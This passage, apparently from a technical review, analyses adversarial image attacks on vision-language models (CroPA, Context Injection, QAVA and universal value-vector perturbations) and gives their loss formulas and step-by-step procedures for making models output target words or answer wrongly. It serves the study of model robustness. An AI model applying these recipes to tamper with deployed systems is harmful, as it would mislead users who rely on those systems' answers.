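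The other three targets show the same pattern. On image-specific questions, the better start changed success by +3.7 points for "bomb", −1.0 for "very good" and +1.6 for "too late". On captions, it added 15 to 25 points. The larger gain on captions is plausible because a caption describes the whole picture, and the starting point moves the whole picture's features towards the target. It is less clear what Stable Diffusion should draw for "too late" or "unknown", and part of the method's success may come from something other than the meaning of the generated picture.

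### Injecting the target into the context

In *Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) attribute CroPA's remaining failures to content that remains from the original image. In one of their examples, the target was "poison" and the altered photograph showed a horse. When asked to categorise the image, BLIP-2 answered "the horse is eating the poison", so the attack had introduced the target without removing the horse.

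The CroPA paper first tried to mislead BLIP-2 with words alone, leaving the image unchanged and starting each prompt with a sentence saying that the image showed the target. On general questions, this produced the answer "dog" 62% of the time, but "unknown" only 5% of the time. A false statement in the text can evidently outweigh a clean image when it names something that a picture could show. The low figure for "unknown" also suggests that a successful CroPA image does more than such a sentence would.

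Their method, the Context Injection Attack, uses the fact that a language model predicts the next word at every position in its input, including the positions of the image vectors. An ordinary attack considers only the predictions that form the answer. Context Injection combines three losses:

$$L=\alpha\big(\beta L_{\text{image}}+(1-\beta)L_{\text{text}}\big)+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{output}} .$$

The image loss falls when the model predicts the target word, say "dog", at the image positions. The text loss falls when it predicts a description such as "This image shows a dog" at the positions of the user's text. The output loss applies to the answer itself. With $\alpha=\beta=0.6$, the values Yang and colleagues used, the three losses have weights of 0.36, 0.24 and 0.40. The attack changes only the pixels and uses no sample prompts. While it runs, it fills the text positions with meaningless characters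 such as "@".

The losses worked much better together than apart. Averaged over 21 target words, the full attack succeeded on 71.9% of questions put to BLIP-2. It reached 31.4% with only the image positions as added context and 30.8% with only the text positions, barely more than Multi-P's 28.5%. Changing the filler from "@" to "!" raised success on questions to 82.6%, so the attack still depended on the text around it.

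Context Injection worked best for words that name visible things. Its average success rate across all prompt types was 92.5% for common objects, 84.6% for harmful ones such as "gun", and 73.4% for words such as "sorry" or "good", which Yang and colleagues suggest are hard to represent in an image. These results conflict with Luo and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from fewer words, that the target's meaning makes no difference. Success rates on questions may be inflated when the target is "yes" or "no". With these targets, Single-P reached 39% and 32% on questions but only 9% and 13% on requests to classify the image, presumably because many of the questions would have received those answers without any attack.

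Yang and colleagues report that Context Injection beats CroPA by a wide margin, but Mittal and colleagues report the opposite. The results below are for BLIP-2, with general questions and a limit of 16/255.

| Who ran the test | Target | CroPA | Context Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | "unknown" | 86% | not tested |
| Yang and colleagues | "unknown" | 42.4% | 76.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | "bomb" | 43.7% | 82.9% |
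| Mittal and colleagues | "bomb" | 81.8% | 34.3% |

Each method did about twice as well when tested by people who had built it or built on it. The settings may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues give a step size of 0.05, close to the limit of 16/255 (about 0.063), while CroPA normally uses 1/255 (about 0.004). If they ran CroPA with 0.05, its pixels would have jumped back and forth across the permitted range.

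A difference in how success was scored could explain why Context Injection did so badly in the later test. Yang and colleagues do not say that the output must match the target exactly, and they present "A dog in this image" as a success for the target "dog". Under the exact matching used for CroPA, that answer would count as a failure. But a looser criterion can't explain Yang and colleagues' low figures for CroPA, because it could only have raised them. We can't tell from the published numbers which attack is stronger. That would require running each with the step size it was designed for and scoring both in the same way.

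## Lowering accuracy on unknown questions through the alignment module

CroPA's untargeted version aims only for wrong answers, but it still had to steer the model away from a different answer for each sample question. Zhang and colleagues removed answers from the objective. Their attack, QAVA ("query-agnostic visual attack"), disturbs the vectors that a Q-Former passes to the language model. They computed it using questions unrelated to the picture.

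### Driving the Q-Former's output away from its clean value

In InstructBLIP, the frozen encoder $u$ turns an image into 257 vectors of 1,408 numbers, from which the Q-Former $h$ makes its 32 vectors of 768 numbers with the question in view. Zhang and colleagues call the Q-Former the alignment module. QAVA maximises the average squared change in its output over $N$ sample questions:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\frac{1}{32\cdot 768}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\sum_{j=1}^{768}\Big(h\big(u(x+\delta),q_n\big)_{ij}-h\big(u(x),q_n\big)_{ij}\Big)^2 .$$

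No answer appears in the formula, so the attacker does not have to know the right one or run the language model.

1. Draw $N$ questions at random from the 214,354 in VQA v2's validation set. For the street photograph, one of them might be "Is the cat asleep?"
2. Run the clean image and each question through the encoder and the Q-Former, and store the 32 output vectors.
3. Add a little random noise to the image.
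4. Run the altered image with each question, and compute the gradient of the average squared change.
5. Move every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that increases the change, and clip the result to within 8/255 of the original.
6. Repeat the last two steps until the attack has taken 20 of them.

The attack needs the random noise to start. On the clean image, every squared difference is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero and gives no direction for changing the image.

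The paper is unclear about how often the attack draws its questions. In the pseudo-code, the attack draws new ones at every step, but the text describes this as a later improvement, which lowered the model's score from 44.85 to 41.14, so the main results presumably use one fixed sample per attack. This matters for the claim that a single random question is enough, because 20 steps with a new question each time would use 20 questions.

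Zhang and colleagues compared QAVA with an end-to-end attack, which raises the language model's loss on an answer. A random question has no correct answer for the picture, so they used the model's answer for the clean image as the one the attack tried to change. InstructBLIP answers such questions even when they ask about something that isn't in the picture, such as a cat.

Leaving out the language model also saves a lot of computation. QAVA with ten random questions needed 6.3 gigabytes of graphics memory and took 387 seconds. The end-to-end attack needed 32.6 gigabytes and took 208 seconds for one known question and 7,788 seconds for 50.

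### Thirty-two photographs with fifty questions each

Testing how much an attack lowers accuracy on questions the attacker has not seen requires many questions about the same image, and few images in VQA v2 have that many. More than 18,000 of the 40,504 images in its validation set have only three questions each, and only about 50 have 50 or more. Zhang and colleagues picked 32 images from this last group and 50 questions about each, 1,600 in total.

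The test is smaller than the number of questions suggests, because one perturbation affects all 50 answers about an image and those answers are therefore not independent. If scores varied between images with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over 32 images would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. The paper's error margins, mostly between 0.5 and 2 points, seem to come from repeating the attack with other random questions on the same images, which would not capture variation between images. Comparisons between attacks are more reliable, since all the attacks used the same images. Photographs with 50 questions may also be unusual in some way.

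The pool of random questions includes the test questions, but this hardly matters because ten random draws would include one of the 50 questions about the image only about once in 430 attacks.

### How far the damage from one question spreads

The most detailed results are for the version of InstructBLIP that uses Vicuna-7B, a conversational language model with 7 billion parameters. The scores are averages over all 50 questions per image.

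| Loss the attack raises | Questions used to compute it | VQA score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 78.00 | |
| End-to-end | 1 of the 50 test questions | 57.07 | 20.93 |
| End-to-end | All 50 test questions | 42.41 | 35.59 |
| End-to-end | 1 random question | 62.81 | 15.19 |
| End-to-end | 25 random questions | 54.53 | 23.47 |
| Q-Former | 1 random question | 45.70 | 32.30 |
| Q-Former | 10 random questions | 44.85 | 33.15 |
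| Q-Former | All 50 test questions | 44.41 | 33.59 |

An attack on a single known question did well over half the damage of an attack on all 50:

$$\frac{78.00-57.07}{78.00-42.41}=\frac{20.93}{35.59}\approx 0.59 .$$

Very little of this drop comes from the attacked question. It is one of 50, so even if its score fell from 78 to zero, the average would fall by only 1.6 points. The other 49 questions must have lost an average of about 20 points. An attacker who wants the model to get the bicycle's colour wrong in the street photograph will often spoil the answers about the dog and the cars without trying to, an effect that Xu and colleagues' experiments could not have revealed.

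The 59% is relative to the attack on all 50 questions, not to the damage done to the attacked question. The 50-question attack is a compromise because one perturbation has to work for every question. A separate perturbation for each question could probably lower the score further, and the one-question attack would then achieve a smaller share of the possible damage.

Most of the attack's effect on unknown questions depends little on the content of the known question. A perturbation computed end to end from one random question lowered the score by 15.19 points, almost three-quarters of the drop from a question about the picture. Raising the loss on a meaningless answer about a nonexistent cat disrupts much of what the model uses to answer real questions. Using more random questions increased the drop, but even 25 achieved only 66% of the drop from attacking all 50 test questions.

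Moving the attack to the Q-Former nearly closed this gap. One random question then achieved 91% of that drop. The score was 43.59 with five random questions, 44.85 with ten and 44.07 with 25, so adding questions had no clear effect. Knowing the 50 test questions also gave the attacker almost no advantage.

Questions that fit the picture were no better than random ones. When Zhang and colleagues had MiniGPT-4, another vision-language model, write ten questions about each image, the score fell to 43.26. When they drew ten questions from ten different types, such as "What animal is" and "What color is", it fell to 43.85. Both scores are within about 1.6 points of the score for ten purely random questions.

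With FlanT5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter language model trained to follow instructions, the number of questions mattered more. InstructBLIP's score fell from 74.54 to 41.54 with one random question and to 34.31 with ten. An end-to-end attack on all 50 test questions lowered it only to 40.91. The best possible perturbation for those 50 questions would lower the score at least as much as one computed on unrelated questions, so the end-to-end attack's perturbation must have been well short of the best. The attack is therefore a poor measure of how much an attacker could gain from knowing the questions.

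Smaller changes to the image also worked. On the Vicuna-7B version, a limit of 4/255 lowered the score to 48.93, a drop almost 90% as large as at 8/255. Raising the limit to 16/255 lowered the score to 38.86. The noise at 8/255 is visible on close inspection. When Zhang and colleagues combined QAVA with a method that hides noise better, the model still scored only 50.67.

### Why yes/no scores stay high

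The damage varied greatly by answer type. The table shows results for the Vicuna-7B version under QAVA with ten random questions. The paper does not give each type's share of the test, so the shares were calculated from its overall and per-type scores.

| Type of answer | Approximate share of the test | Clean score | Score under attack | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 39% | 94.29 | 73.83 | 22% |
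| Number | 12% | 69.68 | 43.25 | 38% |
| Other | 49% | 66.98 | 22.11 | 67% |

Yes/no questions supplied nearly two-thirds of the points that remained after the attack, mainly because a wrong answer to them is harder to produce by accident. If the altered features contain no useful information about whether a dog is present, the language model will still answer "yes" or "no" and be right about half the time. A guess about a bicycle's colour is less likely to be right because there are a dozen colours to choose from. QAVA increases the distance from the clean vectors without preferring any direction, so it cannot specifically push a "yes" towards "no".

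Zhang and colleagues did not measure scores without the image, so one can only estimate the share of the image's contribution that the attack removed. Random guessing would score about 50 on yes/no questions, so the attack removed 20.46 of the 44.29 points above that level, or 46%. Answering "2" to every number question would score about 27, judging by the share of "how many" questions in VQA v2's training data with that answer, so the attack removed about 62% for number questions. Guesses are rarely right on the other questions, so the figure stays near 67%. If a model could answer 60% of the yes/no questions correctly from their wording, the figure for those questions would rise from 46% to 60%. Much of the difference between question types may therefore come from guessing.

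Yes/no scores stayed high on some models, but on the FlanT5-XL version, an attack using ten random questions lowered the score from 91.31 to 55.42, close to chance. Zhang and colleagues also ran QAVA with Carlini and Wagner's penalty-based method, which lowered the yes/no score to 18.41. With the end-to-end loss, the same method left the score at 80.45 using 25 random questions and at 73.21 using all 50 test questions.

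The score of 18.41 probably means that the model often stopped answering "yes" or "no", much as LLaVA returned fragments of text under VT-Attack. It is less likely that the model kept answering and got four out of five questions wrong, because that would require features that point to the opposite answer, and QAVA's objective contains no information about answers. The paper does not show what the model wrote. It also does not report the size of these perturbations, so the results are not comparable with those at a limit of 8/255.

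### A Q-Former that never receives the question

Zhang and colleagues also attacked four versions of BLIP-2. Their formula feeds the question to the Q-Former in every model, but BLIP-2's Q-Former almost certainly did not receive it in these tests. Li and colleagues gave it the question only after further training on VQA data, which raised BLIP-2's score with FlanT5-XL to 81.55. Without that training, BLIP-2 scored 63.1 with FlanT5-XL and 65.2 with the larger FlanT5-XXL on the VQA v2 validation set. Zhang and colleagues measured clean scores of 62.05 and 62.10, so they probably used the untuned models. The BLIP-2 code in vLLM, a software library for running language models, also passes the Q-Former only its query vectors and the image features.

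If so, the choice of random questions has no effect on QAVA against BLIP-2, because the terms in the sum over questions are identical and the attack uses no text. Comparing BLIP-2 with InstructBLIP is then a way to test how much question-awareness protects against an attacker who does not know what users will ask. The percentages in brackets are relative losses from the clean score.

| Model | Clean | End-to-end loss, 25 random questions | Q-Former loss, 10 random questions |
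|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, OPT-2.7B | 45.64 | 34.56 (24%) | 19.15 (58%) |
| BLIP-2, OPT-6.7B | 48.26 | 15.25 (68%) | 19.49 (60%) |
| BLIP-2, FlanT5-XL | 62.05 | 29.39 (53%) | 32.28 (48%) |
| BLIP-2, FlanT5-XXL | 62.10 | 29.11 (53%) | 26.93 (57%) |
| InstructBLIP, FlanT5-XL | 74.54 | 49.78 (33%) | 34.31 (54%) |
| InstructBLIP, FlanT5-XXL | 73.02 | 48.57 (33%) | 34.32 (53%) |
| InstructBLIP, Vicuna-7B | 78.00 | 54.53 (30%) | 44.85 (43%) |
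| InstructBLIP, Vicuna-13B | 67.87 | 53.19 (22%) | 42.90 (37%) |

Only the FlanT5 rows compare BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP on the same language model. Under the Q-Former loss, BLIP-2 lost 48% of its score with FlanT5-XL and InstructBLIP lost 54%. With FlanT5-XXL, BLIP-2 lost 57% and InstructBLIP lost 53%. Giving the question to the Q-Former, as InstructBLIP does, did not consistently protect the model.

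Under the end-to-end loss, attacks using random questions lower BLIP-2's score by 53% with both FlanT5 models, but InstructBLIP's by only 33%. One would expect this if question-awareness limited how far the damage spreads. In BLIP-2, an attack computed with "Is the cat asleep?" disturbs the same vectors that the language model will use to count the cars. InstructBLIP produces different vectors for the question about the cars, and the attack did not optimise against those. Such a limit would also explain why the Q-Former loss did more damage than the end-to-end loss on all four InstructBLIP models but on only two of the four BLIP-2 models. If damage from random questions already spreads in BLIP-2, the Q-Former loss has less room to improve on the end-to-end loss.

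However, the two models also differ in their training. Dai and colleagues built InstructBLIP by training BLIP-2's Q-Former further on 13 datasets, including VQA v2's training questions, whereas the untuned BLIP-2 had learned only from captioned images. The extra training raised the clean score by 11 to 12 points and may also have made InstructBLIP's answers harder to change, which would have nothing to do with where the question enters the model. BLIP-2 with OPT-2.7B doesn't fit the pattern, since the end-to-end attack lowered its score by only 24%. OPT models have no instruction training, and there is no OPT-based InstructBLIP to compare with.

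A better comparison would have included the versions of InstructBLIP that Dai and colleagues had trained on the same data, with both FlanT5-XL and Vicuna-7B, but without giving the instruction to the Q-Former. The Vicuna-7B version scored only one point lower on GQA than the standard version. Attacking these versions alongside the standard ones would have kept the training data and language model fixed and changed only whether the Q-Former receives the question.

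### Other photographs and other tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested QAVA on VizWiz, a dataset of photographs taken by blind people who wanted a question answered. The test set has 8,000 photographs with one question each, which addresses the concern about using only 32 images. They computed QAVA with ten random questions from VQA v2 and compared it with an end-to-end attack computed with the photograph's actual question.

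| Attack | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.08 | 81.74 | 28.10 | 39.14 | 10.99 |
| End-to-end, with the actual question | 10.48 | 63.71 | 8.25 | 8.44 | 6.93 |
| QAVA, with ten random questions | 10.69 | 59.04 | 7.78 | 9.54 | 5.85 |

Knowing the question made a difference of only 0.21 points overall, but the end-to-end attack again looks weak. The model was right on about 82% of the yes/no questions, so an attack that reversed every answer would have left a score below 20. The end-to-end attack left 63.71, so it often failed even when the question was known. QAVA matches a 20-step end-to-end attack on VizWiz, but a better attack might benefit much more from knowing the question.

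Zhang and colleagues then used perturbations computed with questions to disrupt captions. They altered 500 images, asked InstructBLIP for a short caption of each, and scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely they resemble captions written by people. The Vicuna-7B version's score fell from 160.5 to 16.9 under QAVA with ten random questions, and to 71.4 under the end-to-end attack with the same number of questions. The other three versions scored between 12.7 and 23.2 under QAVA and between 43.1 and 60.6 under the end-to-end attack.

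Captioning is a harder test than other questions of how far an attack's effect spreads, because a perturbation could change answers to questions and still leave a description of the scene mostly intact. The end-to-end attack preserved much of the description. QAVA used no captions or captioning prompts, yet it cut the Vicuna-7B caption score by around 90%. The difference from the VQA results is probably due in part to guessing, which can keep up scores on yes/no questions but not on captions.

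QAVA also worked on photographs from other collections. InstructBLIP's accuracy at naming the object in ImageNet photographs fell from 81.0% to 34.8%, and its score on OK-VQA fell from 56.9 to 23.85.

### From one model to another

Perturbations computed on one BLIP-2 or InstructBLIP model worked almost as well on the others, and sometimes better. The table gives scores on the 1,600 questions for two of the eight models.

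| Model used to compute the perturbation | Score of BLIP-2, FlanT5-XL | Score of InstructBLIP, Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.05 | 78.00 |
| BLIP-2, OPT-2.7B | 27.63 | 44.93 |
| BLIP-2, FlanT5-XL | 32.28 | 48.10 |
| InstructBLIP, FlanT5-XL | 28.18 | 45.34 |
| InstructBLIP, Vicuna-7B | 22.85 | 44.85 |
| InstructBLIP, Vicuna-13B | 22.20 | 43.41 |

Perturbations computed on BLIP-2 with OPT-2.7B lowered InstructBLIP's score to 44.93, and those computed on InstructBLIP itself lowered it to 44.85. If BLIP-2's Q-Former did not receive the question, then an attack that used no text and was computed on a model with a different language model lowered the score almost as much as InstructBLIP's own. The score of BLIP-2 with FlanT5-XL fell less under its own perturbations than under those from any other model in the study.

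CroPA's targeted perturbations had hardly ever transferred between these two families of models. Forcing a particular word requires the second model to process the altered features the same way as the first, but making an answer wrong only requires those features to be wrong. The models also have a lot in common, because the versions of InstructBLIP that Dai and colleagues built all use the same frozen image encoder, and their Q-Formers started from BLIP-2's.

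MiniGPT-4 combines BLIP-2's encoder and Q-Former with Vicuna. Perturbations computed on InstructBLIP lowered MiniGPT-4's caption score from 89.7 to between 12.9 and 18.0. LLaVA has a different image encoder and no Q-Former, and the same kind of perturbation lowered its caption score only from 116.9 to between 79.9 and 86.5.

LLaVA's answers to questions held up even better. Its score on the 1,600 questions fell from 78.32 to between 63.86 and 68.76, depending on the InstructBLIP model and the settings, while InstructBLIP with Vicuna-7B lost 33 points to perturbations computed on that same model. For the LLaVA test, Zhang and colleagues had added two standard methods for improving transfer. They varied the image at random during the attack and carried over part of the gradient from earlier steps. Carrying over gradients improved the attack by three to four points when they computed it on the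 Vicuna versions, and by less than one point on the FlanT5 versions.

### Why unrelated questions suffice

Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation that they have no plausible explanation for why unrelated questions work. The results themselves suggest one. For small changes, the disturbance in the Q-Former's output is approximately

$$h\big(u(x+\delta),q\big)-h\big(u(x),q\big)\;\approx\;J_q\,\Delta u,\qquad \Delta u=u(x+\delta)-u(x).$$

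$J_q$ describes how strongly the Q-Former's output responds to each change in the encoder's features when the question is $q$. The change in the features, $\Delta u$, is the same for every question because the encoder doesn't receive the question. QAVA looks for pixels that make $J_q\,\Delta u$ large for a random question. $J_q\,\Delta u$ will also be large for a user's question if the Q-Former responds to many of the same features for both questions. In BLIP-2, $J_q$ does not depend on the question, so $J_q\,\Delta u$ is identical for both.

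The transfer results support this account. Perturbations made on BLIP-2 also work well on InstructBLIP, which suggests that the question used during the attack doesn't matter much. They do less damage on LLaVA, which has a different encoder.

The same reasoning suggests why the end-to-end loss needs better questions. The language model receives 24,576 numbers, and the probability of one answer responds most strongly to changing them in one direction. An attack on "Is the cat asleep?" follows the direction that matters for that answer, but a question about the number of cars may depend on another. QAVA rewards change in every direction, so it is more likely to include the one a later question depends on. When the attacker knows all 50 questions, the end-to-end loss also covers the relevant directions. On the Vicuna-7B version, it then lowered accuracy slightly more than the Q-Former loss did,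 to 42.41 against 44.41. This explanation fits BLIP-2 less well, because the end-to-end loss with random questions lowered accuracy more than QAVA did on two of the four models.

Three simple experiments would test it: running QAVA on InstructBLIP with an empty prompt, attacking the encoder's output while ignoring the Q-Former, or measuring how similar the changes in the 32 vectors are for two different questions. Zhang and colleagues report none of these. They describe the alignment module as the vulnerable part of the model, but they compared an attack at the Q-Former's output only with an attack at the end of the whole model, so their results do not distinguish a weakness in the Q-Former from one in the encoder before it. Mei and colleagues' VEAttack results on LLaVA show that attacking the encoder works even in a model with no Q-Former.

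Zhang and colleagues propose training the alignment module on perturbed images, which would take little compute because the language model does not have to run. This would help if the Q-Former can learn to ignore the disturbance, but the frozen encoder would still produce it. They also suggest suppressing the module's output when a question has nothing to do with the image. This seems unlikely to stop QAVA, because the attacker asks the unrelated questions on a private copy of the model, while users ask about the dog, the bicycle and the cars in the altered street photograph.

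## One perturbation for every image and every question

An attacker who uses QAVA doesn't need to know the question but still has to compute a new perturbation for every photograph. In *Doubly-Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Kim, Kim and Kim (2024) looked for a single pattern that would lower a model's accuracy on any photograph and any question. They computed it using only the image encoder, without a question, a correct answer or a language model.

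### Queries, keys and values

The encoders in LLaVA and InstructBLIP are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and represent each patch by a vector. In every layer, attention lets each patch take in information from the others. The layer computes a query $Q_i$, a key $K_i$ and a value $V_i$ for each patch $i$, and combines them as follows, where $d$ is the length of a key:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(Q_i\cdot K_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m\exp(Q_i\cdot K_m/\sqrt d)},\qquad o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,V_j .$$

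The queries and keys determine the weights $a_{ij}$, which set how much patch $i$ draws on patch $j$. The values hold the content that passes between patches. For example, a patch on the bicycle's frame might give most of its weight to patches on the wheels and take in their values. This attention within the encoder is separate from the attention MCB uses to select cells for a question.

Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether disturbing the weights or the values would do more damage, and at what depth. They divided each encoder's layers into early, middle and late thirds and trained a separate pattern for each option. They tested the patterns on naming the main object in 1,000 ImageNet photographs and on questions from ScienceQA. An attack on object naming counted as successful if the answer was no longer similar enough to the answer for the clean image. The table gives success rates in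 per cent.

| What the pattern disturbs | Object naming: LLaVA-1.5 | Object naming: InstructBLIP | ScienceQA: LLaVA-1.5 | ScienceQA: InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, early layers | 65.8 | 45.1 | 32.2 | 49.8 |
| Weights, middle layers | 88.3 | 67.5 | 33.9 | 49.5 |
| Weights, late layers | 29.7 | 20.4 | 29.3 | 46.9 |
| Values, early layers | 65.5 | 62.7 | 32.1 | 50.5 |
| Values, middle layers | 93.6 | 93.7 | 98.2 | 54.9 |
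| Values, late layers | 36.2 | 66.4 | 29.1 | 52.5 |
| Values, all layers | 21.8 | 40.5 | 28.0 | 50.3 |

Value vectors in the middle layers were the best target on both models and both tasks. But the ScienceQA rates seem to be the share of wrong answers, and without any attack LLaVA-1.5 gets 26.6% of these questions wrong and InstructBLIP 45.7%. The best pattern therefore added only about nine points on InstructBLIP. The evidence for targeting value vectors comes mostly from object naming and from the 98.2% for LLaVA-1.5.

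Disturbing the values in all layers worked much worse than disturbing only those in the middle layers, even though it disturbs the middle layers too. This is probably because training on an average over all layers favors changes that are easy to make but hardly affect the answer.

When Kim and colleagues shifted the range of layers in smaller steps, ranges from the middle to the late layers worked best, and the number of layers made little difference. They chose layers 14 to 17 of the 24 in CLIP, LLaVA's encoder, and layers 14 to 28 of the 39 in EVA-CLIP, InstructBLIP's encoder.

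### Training one pattern on 200,000 photographs

The objective compares an image's value vectors with and without the pattern:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}D\big(V_l(x),\,V_l(x+\delta)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the set of chosen layers, $V_l(x)$ holds the value vectors of layer $l$, and $D$ is a distance based on cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The attack is label-free because the formula needs only the photograph. The attacker doesn't have to know that the picture shows a bicycle or what someone will ask about it.

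To make the pattern work on many images, the training applies this objective to 200,000 ImageNet photographs, 200 from each of 1,000 categories.

1. Take eight photographs and run each through the frozen encoder, storing its value vectors.
2. Add the current pattern to all eight and run them through the encoder again.
3. Compute how much the value vectors have changed, averaged over the layers and photographs.
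4. Compute the gradient of this average with respect to the pattern, and update the pattern to increase the change.
5. Keep every value in the pattern within 16/255 and move on to the next eight photographs.

Three passes through the photographs take 75,000 updates. The updates favour changes that work on most of the photographs, because a change that helps on one and hurts on the others gains little. After training, the attacker only has to add the pattern to a new photograph, whereas CroPA's optimisation takes minutes for each one.

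The limit of 16/255 is the same as CroPA's and twice QAVA's. Kim and colleagues chose it because it gave the highest success rates among the limits they tried.

### What happened to the answers

Kim and colleagues say no universal attack on this kind of model was available for comparison, so they adapted three image-specific ones. The first moves the encoder's summary of the image away from the image's correct ImageNet label, and the second moves it away from the clean image's summary. The third does both and is a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' VT-Attack.

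The table gives percentage scores for two of the models, both of which use a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna language model. In each row, the middle figure for a model is its lowest score under any of the three adapted attacks. For captions, the score is the share of new captions that matched the model's own clean caption of the same image better than its clean captions of other images. POPE consists of questions about whether a named object is in the picture, and the correct answer to half of them is "yes".

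| Test | LLaVA-1.5: clean | Adapted attacks | New pattern | InstructBLIP: clean | Adapted attacks | New pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object naming | 22.0 | 18.2 | 1.0 | 26.0 | 10.6 | 2.0 |
| Captions | 66.2 | 30.7 | 1.7 | 82.6 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| VQA v2 | 80.0 | 69.6 | 0.3 | 75.6 | 57.7 | 46.8 |
| ScienceQA | 73.4 | 69.4 | 0.7 | 54.3 | 45.8 | 44.6 |
| TextVQA | 61.3 | 54.1 | 0.6 | 32.5 | 26.6 | 26.3 |
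| POPE, popular objects | 87.5 | 80.3 | 50.1 | 85.5 | 78.4 | 66.9 |

The pattern worked on new pictures as well as new questions. Kim and colleagues trained it on ImageNet, while the photographs in VQA v2 and POPE come from COCO. The pattern made for LLaVA-1.5 also lowered the VQA v2 score of the older LLaVA, which uses the same image encoder, from 56.6 to 2.1.

A score of 0.3 on VQA v2 is far below what guessing would give, so missing visual evidence can't explain it. LLaVA-1.5 repeated a meaningless phrase instead of answering, whatever the question. Its score of about 50 on POPE probably comes from the scoring method, since a program that counts any answer without a "no" as "yes" would mark meaningless answers correct about half the time.

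Another test by Kim and colleagues helps to separate the damage to LLaVA-1.5's vision from the damage to its language. They trained a second pattern using mean squared error instead of cosine similarity as the distance. It disrupted object naming just as well, with a success rate of 93.8% against 93.6%. But LLaVA-1.5 got only 33.8% of the ScienceQA questions wrong, about seven points more than without an attack, compared with 98.2% under the cosine version. A pattern can therefore stop the model from recognising most objects while leaving it able to answer science questions, many of which it can probably work out from the text. The additional errors under the cosine version must come largely from the breakdown in language.

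InstructBLIP's result is more informative about vision because the model kept answering in a suitable format. It lost 38% of its VQA v2 score. QAVA reduced InstructBLIP's score by 37%, using a language model of the same size. Its limit on pixel changes was half as large, but it made a separate perturbation for every photograph. The two studies used different sets of questions, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

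Kim and colleagues did not measure scores without the image, so we can't tell how much of the image's contribution the pattern removed. It would be 94% if InstructBLIP scored 45 on VQA v2 with no image, but 63% if it scored 30.

POPE has a clearer baseline for guessing. On popular objects, InstructBLIP's score fell from 35.5 points above chance to 16.9, so it kept nearly half of its advantage over guessing. This version asks about absent objects that are common in photographs, so a model that can't see the image can't do well by saying "yes" to common things and "no" to rare ones. In the hardest version, which asks about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture, InstructBLIP still scored 61.5, down from 82.8. The language model evidently still received some visual evidence and could use it to answer the questions.

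The captions show little of that evidence, and InstructBLIP's captioning score fell from 82.6 to 1.5. Mei and colleagues found the same difference between captions and answers with their image-specific attack.

The new pattern's advantage over the adapted attacks is less certain than it appears from the table. On ScienceQA and TextVQA, InstructBLIP's scores under the new pattern were within about a point of its scores under the best adapted attack. Some adapted attacks may also have done worse because they compare an image with a text label, so they have to disturb the encoder's summary of the picture. Mei and colleagues found that this damages LLaVA less than disturbing the patch vectors does. A fairer test of targeting value vectors would compare the new pattern with a universal pattern trained to disturb the encoder's final patch vectors.

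Random noise of the same size wasn't tested either. But the adapted attacks also add noise, presumably within the same limit, and the weakest of them lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on VQA v2 by only about five points, so the strength of the noise alone can't explain the larger drop.

### Different pictures, nearly the same vectors

Kim and colleagues plotted the value vectors as images, with one row for each patch and one column for each vector element. The rows differ for a clean photograph, but adding the pattern produces vertical stripes in the plots for CLIP, which means that the patches' value vectors have become alike. The stripes appear in the same places for different photographs. In EVA-CLIP, the values become only partly uniform, which fits InstructBLIP's higher scores.

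This suggests why one pattern can work for every image and every question. Suppose the perturbed encoder gives every patch the same vector $c$, whatever the picture. Whenever a later part of the model takes a weighted average of the patches, with weights $a_i(q)$ that depend on the question and sum to one, the result is

$$\sum_i a_i(q)\,c\;=\;c .$$

Attention can't limit the damage because every location contains the same vector $c$, so the model gets $c$ whether it attends to the bicycle or the cars. Since $c$ is also the same for every photograph, the answer becomes $g(c,q)$, which depends on the question but not on the picture. Copying another image's features has a similar effect, except that here all photographs get the same substitute.

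The real vectors are only approximately alike, so this is a limiting case. InstructBLIP's performance on POPE shows that differences remain.

The objective only rewards movement away from the clean values and doesn't require a common vector. But a fixed pattern has to move thousands of different photographs at once, and pushing them all in one direction may be the easiest way to do so. This would also fit the few dominant labels that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' universal patterns produced in image classifiers. One could check this explanation by asking InstructBLIP the same question about many altered photographs and counting how often it gives the same answer.

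The plots also complicate the claim that the middle layers are the most vulnerable. The distortion was already present at layer 9 in CLIP, well before the layers that the objective used, and at layer 3 in EVA-CLIP. Information in these encoders only moves forward, so the pattern must have changed the early layers first, and the later ones inherited at least part of that change. Kim and colleagues instead describe the distortion as spreading to earlier layers. The layer tests show which layers make the best training target, but the damage may begin in other layers.

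### A shared perturbation built on CroPA

CroPA's perturbations worked across prompts but almost never on other images. Luo and colleagues suggested that training on several images would fix this. Mittal and colleagues tried it by using CroPA's optimisation to train one shared perturbation, again limited to 16/255, on a set of images and testing it on images outside the set.

They also tried two ways of varying the training images. SCMix, from *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models* (2024), blends two random crops of a photograph and then mixes in a little of another photograph. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another. Both are meant to stop the perturbation from relying on details of particular training images.

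| Training of the shared perturbation | General questions | Image-specific questions | Classification | Captions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroPA alone | 35.0% | 49.2% | 40.0% | 50.0% | 43.6% |
| CroPA with SCMix | 65.6% | 71.6% | 50.0% | 95.0% | 70.6% |
| CroPA with CutMix | 45.2% | 72.4% | 50.0% | 55.0% | 55.7% |

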